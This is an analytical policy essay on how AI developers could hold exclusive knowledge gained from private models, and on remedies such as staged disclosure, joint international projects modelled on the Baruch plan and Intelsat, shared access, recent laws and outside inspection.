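James Anton and Dennis Yao described a way around the problem in their 1994 paper *Expropriation and Inventions*. The inventor reveals the idea to a manufacturer for free, then threatens to tell a competitor. If the battery is worth $100 million to the manufacturer when no one else can make it, but only $30 million to each company when two can, the manufacturer would pay up to $70 million for the inventor's silence. Because the manufacturer is paying for exclusivity, the knowledge reaches only one more party.

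The owner of an insight can sometimes prove that it works without disclosing it. If the fragment-length test for Alzheimer's works, its owner could ask a buyer for 500 coded blood samples, return the diagnoses and let the buyer compare them with the patients' records, without revealing the formula. Using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, the owner of a mathematical proof can in principle convince someone that it is valid without showing any of it. Neither approach works for advice that can be tested only by following it.

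Without such a method, showing enough to convince people tends to reveal the secret. The Yang–Mills committee published the Lean code but withheld the written explanation. According to Woit's post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, within hours other groups were using AI agents to derive their own explanations from the code.

Outsiders with ideas face the same problem when they talk to a company with a better model. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician in New York, accused OpenAI of building its Navier–Stokes solution on his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher. OpenAI denies this. In *Getting Access*, Woit reports hearing that a physics workshop held academics-only sessions because participants feared that the companies would take any idea they mentioned and finish it first. This is second-hand, but the fear makes sense. An insight is worth most to whoever can develop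 it fastest, probably the holder of the best model, so the holder would gain knowledge from outsiders more easily than they would gain it from the holder.

Arrow's problem also gives a holder a reason not to share even if it doesn't want power. If it can't get a fair price for an insight, it may do better to enter the industry itself, buying the factories or hiring the staff it lacks.

### What a holder leaves out

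Arrow's buyer knows that something is for sale, but the public may not know that a developer has unpublished insights. When the developer publishes some of what it has learned, outsiders can examine those items, but they can't examine or count the ones it left out.

Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that a seller who can prove the quality of its goods will usually have to do so. Buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide, so every seller with better than the worst goods has a reason to speak. This depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a seller can hide bad news by staying silent if buyers think it may not know the quality itself.

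A developer that studies a private model is in Dye's position. Suppose outsiders think there is a 5% chance that it has found a fast way to factorise large numbers, which would break RSA and much of today's encryption. If the developer would keep such a discovery secret, outsiders would see the same silence whether or not it had made one, so their estimate should stay at 5%. Publishing 722 other results doesn't lower that estimate, and the mathematical skill on display might even lead them to raise it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has made such a discovery, and companies do sometimes publish such findings. Willison mentions that Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in cryptography and announced them, but announcing some weaknesses can't show that there are no others.

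Leaving out failures misleads people in the other direction, by making a model look more reliable than it is. When OpenAI released its ten results in the summer, it said each had cost under $2,000, and Willison noticed that it didn't say how many problems it had spent as much on without solving. In October it gave the total, about 4,000. Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too, which the company says number in the thousands. The list would show where the model is weak, which a rival might find more useful than another theorem.

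As a remedy, AGMAI proposes that a company document how its AI came to work on each problem, how the company chose the problems, and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. Knowing how the company chose them would help most, because outsiders could then see whole areas that it had left out. OpenAI has not made clear how its problems were chosen. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were too specialised for anyone at the company to have thought of, and suspected that the model had chosen them. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point.

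As a partial remedy, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of several reports on flaws it couldn't yet describe. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a document, and it changes if the document does. When Anthropic later releases a report, readers can check that it existed on the original date. Until then, they know that Anthropic is withholding something and roughly how much. They learn nothing about findings that Anthropic chose not to hash.

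Both remedies rely on the holder to list its own secrets. OpenAI supplied the figure of 4,000 problems, and nobody outside the company could check it against the questions staff had put to the model. That would require access to the company's records, which neither AGMAI nor the physicists' committee is known to have had.

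## Sharing control: joint institutions and outside inspection

A developer that publishes findings or shares its profits still decides what to study and what to leave out. To change that, other parties would have to share control of the model or gain the right to watch the people who study it. American officials considered both options for atomic energy in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

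### The plan for an atomic authority

In January 1946, a State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. One was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the plants that made material for bombs, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do other research and run safer reactors under licence.

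The consultants didn't think inspectors alone could hold countries to a promise not to build bombs. If every country could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine was really for, whereas if only the Authority could mine it, any other mine would be a violation. A ban on training large AI models outside a joint project could work in a similar way, because a big training run needs a data centre that outsiders may notice. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice people studying a model that already exists.

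The Authority would study explosives itself so that it could recognise new dangers. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the proposal to the United Nations as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He wanted the Authority to be the world's leader in atomic knowledge, and spoke of "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". Under the plan, the most dangerous knowledge would therefore have remained exclusive, but an international staff would have held it instead of American scientists.

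The Authority's plants and stockpiles would be spread among countries. A government that seized the ones on its territory would alarm the others, which would still have theirs. Baruch estimated that such a government might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A member can copy a finding without taking it away from anyone, so the others would get no such warning.

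The United States would release its own knowledge in stages. Acheson's committee suggested at least four:

1. During the negotiations, it would disclose the theory that other countries needed to judge the plan.
2. When the Authority came into existence, it would receive most of the remaining science, but not the practical know-how.
3. When the Authority was ready to run plants, it would receive the know-how for that.
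4. When it was ready to take over research on explosives, it would learn how to build the bomb.

The committee estimated that the first disclosure might save up to a year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build a bomb within five years. The United States could keep making bombs for part of the transition, and it would still have its factories and experienced staff if the plan collapsed.

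The consultants also thought the other side's delegates would need to understand the whole field well enough to recognise that the Americans hadn't withheld anything important. Outsiders have no similar assurance that a developer has told them everything important about an unreleased AI model.

### Why the plan failed

The consultants' version relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added swift penalties and insisted that no country could use its United Nations veto to protect itself from them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the control system was working.

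The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons to come first. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on documents from Stalin's archive, describes Foreign Minister Molotov attacking the Baruch Plan in October 1946 as a device for preserving the American monopoly. On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *1946*, a reprinted newspaper report on the vote (Kihss, 1946), reports that the Soviet delegate, Gromyko, again objected to losing the veto. The Soviet Union still had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

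A more generous offer might have failed too. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Still, the archive shows that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position seemed to reject verification altogether. The Wilson Center cautions that this doesn't mean he thought an agreement possible or desirable. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period, finds that radical schemes for control can win broad support, though in this case that wasn't enough.

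An AI leader would face the same problem with less time to solve it. The leader won't want to disclose much before controls work, and a follower that expects to catch up won't want to accept controls that leave the leader ahead. In 1946, the consultants expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, so knowledge disclosed over several years would still have been useful to other countries. If AI rivals are only months behind, they may discover most of what the leader is offering before the second stage of disclosure.

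### Who would own a joint AI model

The simplest model for a joint AI project is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council. The founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. An AI laboratory that copied these rules would not have exclusive knowledge of its findings, but it would have to release the dangerous ones too.

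The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be far more secretive. It would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, in highly secure facilities, while its member states banned such work everywhere else. Members would share the benefits. The design resembles that of the Atomic Development Authority, which would also have had a monopoly on the most dangerous research.

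In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist behind the Scientist AI proposal, suggested a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries, publicly funded but independent of any one government. He preferred several laboratories because a single one could fail or fall into the wrong hands. The laboratories would work on safe AI and on defences against dangerous AI, and could keep some of that work confidential.

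Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks instead to the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964. Votes were weighted by use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%, but important decisions also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%. For some of these decisions, that requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of disagreement. The network covered the world by 1969. The American share of the vote was later capped at 40%.

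Members also received free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Forethought says this access was one of the main benefits for the European allies, who couldn't have built a rival system. A similar rule in an AI project would entitle every member to the project's insights. But advanced AI would matter more militarily than communications satellites did, so the United States might refuse to share as much. Forethought suggests giving a few founding members full access and the others less.

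A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns the idea into a draft treaty. The note describes itself as work in progress and probably wrong in its details, but it is specific enough to show where control would lie. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which together have about 9% of the world's population. Other countries could join later, and members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission.

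| Design | Members | Votes | Who holds the model | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with CERN's rules | Member states | One each | The laboratory | Everyone |
| MAGIC | States that sign | Members govern collectively | The consortium alone | Members share the benefits |
| Draft treaty based on Intelsat | Nine founders, then others | 52% for the United States | Founders each hold part of the encrypted weights | The project owns them |
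| Bengio's network | Laboratories in several countries | No central vote | Each laboratory | Other laboratories, with some work confidential |

### A vote on the weights is not a right to the findings

Under the draft treaty, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part. Two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to decrypt them. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These measures would make it hard for the United States to take the model for itself.

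The safeguards on the model's weights would do less to control what people learn from the model. The project would pay one or more companies to develop the AI, and somebody has to run the decrypted model to test it, so company staff would have the first chance to study it. The project would own the intellectual property. The treaty gives members a share of the profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy advanced chips, but it doesn't list a right to see the findings. A member could therefore help guard the weights without knowing what others had learned from them.

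The voting rules leave a similar gap. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the company, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. Which questions to put to the model isn't on the list, so the United States could apparently decide that with its 52%. Even on major decisions, its weight could grow. The treaty reserves 23% of the shares for later buyers, and companies that buy them get no vote. If companies bought them all and those votes simply lapsed, the American share would be

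52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 68%,

which is more than two thirds. Only the rule about six founders would then restrain it.

Adding Intelsat's right to technical data would fix this for members, but membership would still be limited. Countries outside the project that promised not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to some of its systems, a share of the profits, and a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. They could not check whether the project had found a way to violate it. The project might also keep its secrets longer than a single company could, because its members would have stopped the closest rivals from training similar models.

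The club's size would make it harder to keep an insight exclusive. In the earlier example, 100 readers kept one exclusive for 8 months on average. If nine countries each supplied 100 readers who leaked at the same rate, s would rise to 4.5 a year. Even if the ban on other projects cut rediscovery to r = 0.1, the mean window would be 1 ÷ 4.6 years, or less than three months. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* similarly objected that a multinational project could hardly stop its technology from spreading. That may be welcome for a scientific insight, but the spread of a weapon design could be disastrous, so the club would have good reason to let only a few people read it.

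Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to an American one because sharing control would limit the power of any one country. Its concerns about an international project include slow decisions and the concentration of power. A joint body makes it harder for one government to use the knowledge against the other members, but does much less to protect the 91% of the world's people who live outside the member countries.

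### The case for a national project

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, worry that American developers don't keep their knowledge exclusive enough. After a year of research and more than 100 interviews, they concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. They argue that the United States has no lead until the laboratories are secure. They add that Beijing may sometimes know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does, because Chinese agencies can spy on American companies and American agencies lawfully can't.

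Much of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and parts of the published text are redacted, so outsiders can't check how extensive the penetration is. But Harris and Harris also cite public cases of espionage, including a former Google engineer who stole AI secrets. They propose a government-backed project with new, secure data centres and intelligence operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. In the simple model of the exclusive window, security would lower the rate of leaks and disruption would lower the rate of rediscovery. If the project worked, it would create the long-lasting exclusive knowledge that private developers struggle to maintain. Harris and Harris hope it would give America a decisive and possibly permanent advantage.

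They accept that this would concentrate power more than anything before it, and call for oversight modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use the technology unchecked. That would suit a system that needs an order each time it is used, as a missile does, because somebody can refuse to carry out the order. But once an official has read how to enter a rival's networks or discredit an opponent, a second official can't take the knowledge back. The oversight would have to apply before anyone asked the model, when it may be hard to tell what the answer will be useful for.

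Harris and Harris also want an "economic offramp", a way to bring the resulting capabilities to ordinary Americans without endangering national security. This would share some of the benefits within one country, but the project would still decide which capabilities were safe to release.

Forethought's coup report advises against centralising development unless it is needed to reduce other risks. Besides concentrating access, a single project would not have to compete for customers, so it would have less reason to share its best systems. It would know far more than anyone else about hiding loyalties in AI, which would make its own audits hard to trust. The army and government would also depend on one supplier, and any flaw in its systems would affect both.

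The report accepts that centralisation could reduce racing and improve security. If a government centralises anyway, it recommends oversight by legislators, courts and ideally allied countries, and letting several organisations sell access to the project's models. These measures would make abuse harder, but would also weaken the secrecy that Harris and Harris consider essential.

### Giving several parties the same capabilities

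Sharing access doesn't require a joint laboratory. A company could keep its model but let several independent bodies use it. Forethought suggests different arrangements for different capabilities:

- **Military research:** no wide sharing, but several government bodies oversee it.
- **Hacking:** first to those who secure critical systems, then more widely.
- **AI research:** to the company's employees and outside auditors, so that nobody can create hidden loyalties that others can't detect.
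- **Strategy and persuasion:** to the public where possible, and otherwise to bodies that include all political parties and foreign governments.

Trusted parties should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. If they can't use a capability themselves, they should at least see records of how others use it. Forethought also warns that equal access to a model means little if one party has far more computing power to run it.

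A study-only holder could let independent teams study the model on its premises. Each team would need its own interpretability researchers and subject specialists, since a legislator with access to the model could learn little from its activations. The teams would also have to choose their own questions, because if they only checked the holder's findings, they would miss whatever the holder had left out.

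Each extra party makes it more likely that someone will notice misuse, but also adds another possible source of leaks. Suppose each party independently has a 50% chance of noticing a given abuse and a 5% chance of causing a serious leak in a year. With k parties, the probability that nobody notices the abuse is 0.5ᵏ, and the probability of at least one serious leak in a year is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Independent parties | Abuse goes unnoticed | Serious leak within a year |
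|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 13% | 14% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |

The figures are invented, but with any similar figures, the first few parties provide most of the protection, while each additional party makes a leak more likely. Three or four would be sensible for a dangerous capability. The parties' independence matters more than their exact number. Three agencies that answer to the same president may all stay silent for the same reason, and three auditors who see only the records a company gives them will miss the same things.

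The right balance also depends on how much harm a leak could do. A leaked recipe for a virus could let one careless recipient cause a catastrophe, while a strategic insight about an election that reaches every party removes its original holder's advantage without causing deaths. Forethought's argument for wide access is strongest for strategy and persuasion, where staged disclosure to defenders helps least.

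### What the law requires for internal models

Sharing access gives other parties some of the holder's power. Inspection is a smaller concession, because the holder only has to let others see what it is doing. Several laws now require some of this, though lawmakers wrote them mainly to prevent disasters.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a report when they make a new model available to others, but not for a model they keep in the laboratory. They must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and send a summary of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state's public records law doesn't cover the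 summaries.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of the knowledge that could make its holder powerful. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and only if the model contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A cheaper battery or a forecast of a rival's strategy wouldn't count. A new way to break encryption might not count either if staff used it themselves, because the clause on cyberattacks concerns a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. Under a study-only strategy, people control every action, so the clause doesn't apply.

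New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reporting helps when something goes wrong, but it doesn't cover a developer that quietly learns something valuable, because that isn't a safety incident.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and to report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. These risks include large-scale manipulation of people as well as weapons, hacking and loss of control, so the code comes closer to covering strategic knowledge than California's law does. But the introductory text of the Act exempts a company's own model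 if it is used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that only studied its model could probably claim that exemption, at least until it used the findings against somebody.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could learn much more than officials who receive a summary every three months. They could test a model before the company announced it, talk to the people who used it, and compare the company's public claims with its records. For example, they could check OpenAI's statement that it gave its unreleased model about 4,000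 mathematical problems.

Whether outside evaluators would discover valuable knowledge depends on what they look for. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could escape or help build a weapon has little reason to ask what the company has learned from it about batteries or bond prices. If the evaluator comes across such knowledge anyway, a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from telling anyone. A company that invited evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

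The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

An auditor can test whether a company follows its own safety rules, but a company that keeps knowledge private without breaking those rules would normally pass the audit. The board committee has even less reason to object, because valuable knowledge that competitors lack is good for shareholders. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. If that person learned what the companies were keeping private, the knowledge would reach the executive branch first. Forethought recommends that information about powerful AI also go to legislators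 from all major parties, because oversight is supposed to restrain the president too.

### How inspectors could look for hidden knowledge

To find out what knowledge a holder is keeping to itself, inspectors would need to see how it uses the model. Forethought recommends that companies tell trusted outsiders who is using their AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power. It also recommends giving auditors enough access to check that this information is accurate and that the company has redacted only what it should. These measures are meant to prevent coups, but the same records could also show which subjects a company had investigated but published nothing about.

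Such records could tell outsiders something even if inspectors never read the findings. Take the earlier example of a 5% chance that a developer has secretly found a fast way to factorise large numbers. Suppose that 80% of developers with such a method would still be spending a lot of computing on the subject, compared with 20% of those without one. If inspectors report heavy spending, the chance rises to

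(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%.

If they report little or none, it falls to about 1%, whereas silence from the developer would have left it at 5%.

To be sure what a developer has learned from its models, inspectors would have to read the findings. They would then have the same exclusive knowledge as the developer and could leak it or trade on it. Rules on confidentiality and trading would reduce this danger but make it harder for inspectors to warn the public. One compromise is to let inspectors describe a finding to a legislative committee without revealing the method. For instance, the committee might learn that a company can break a common form of encryption, and could order the company to warn the people who rely on that encryption.

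Inspection works best when staff learn by running the model, because each question leaves a record. Microscope AI, in which researchers learn by examining the network itself, is harder to inspect. The tools can record which parts of the network a researcher examined but not what the researcher concluded, so an inspector could review months of activation data and still miss an idea that a biologist got from it.
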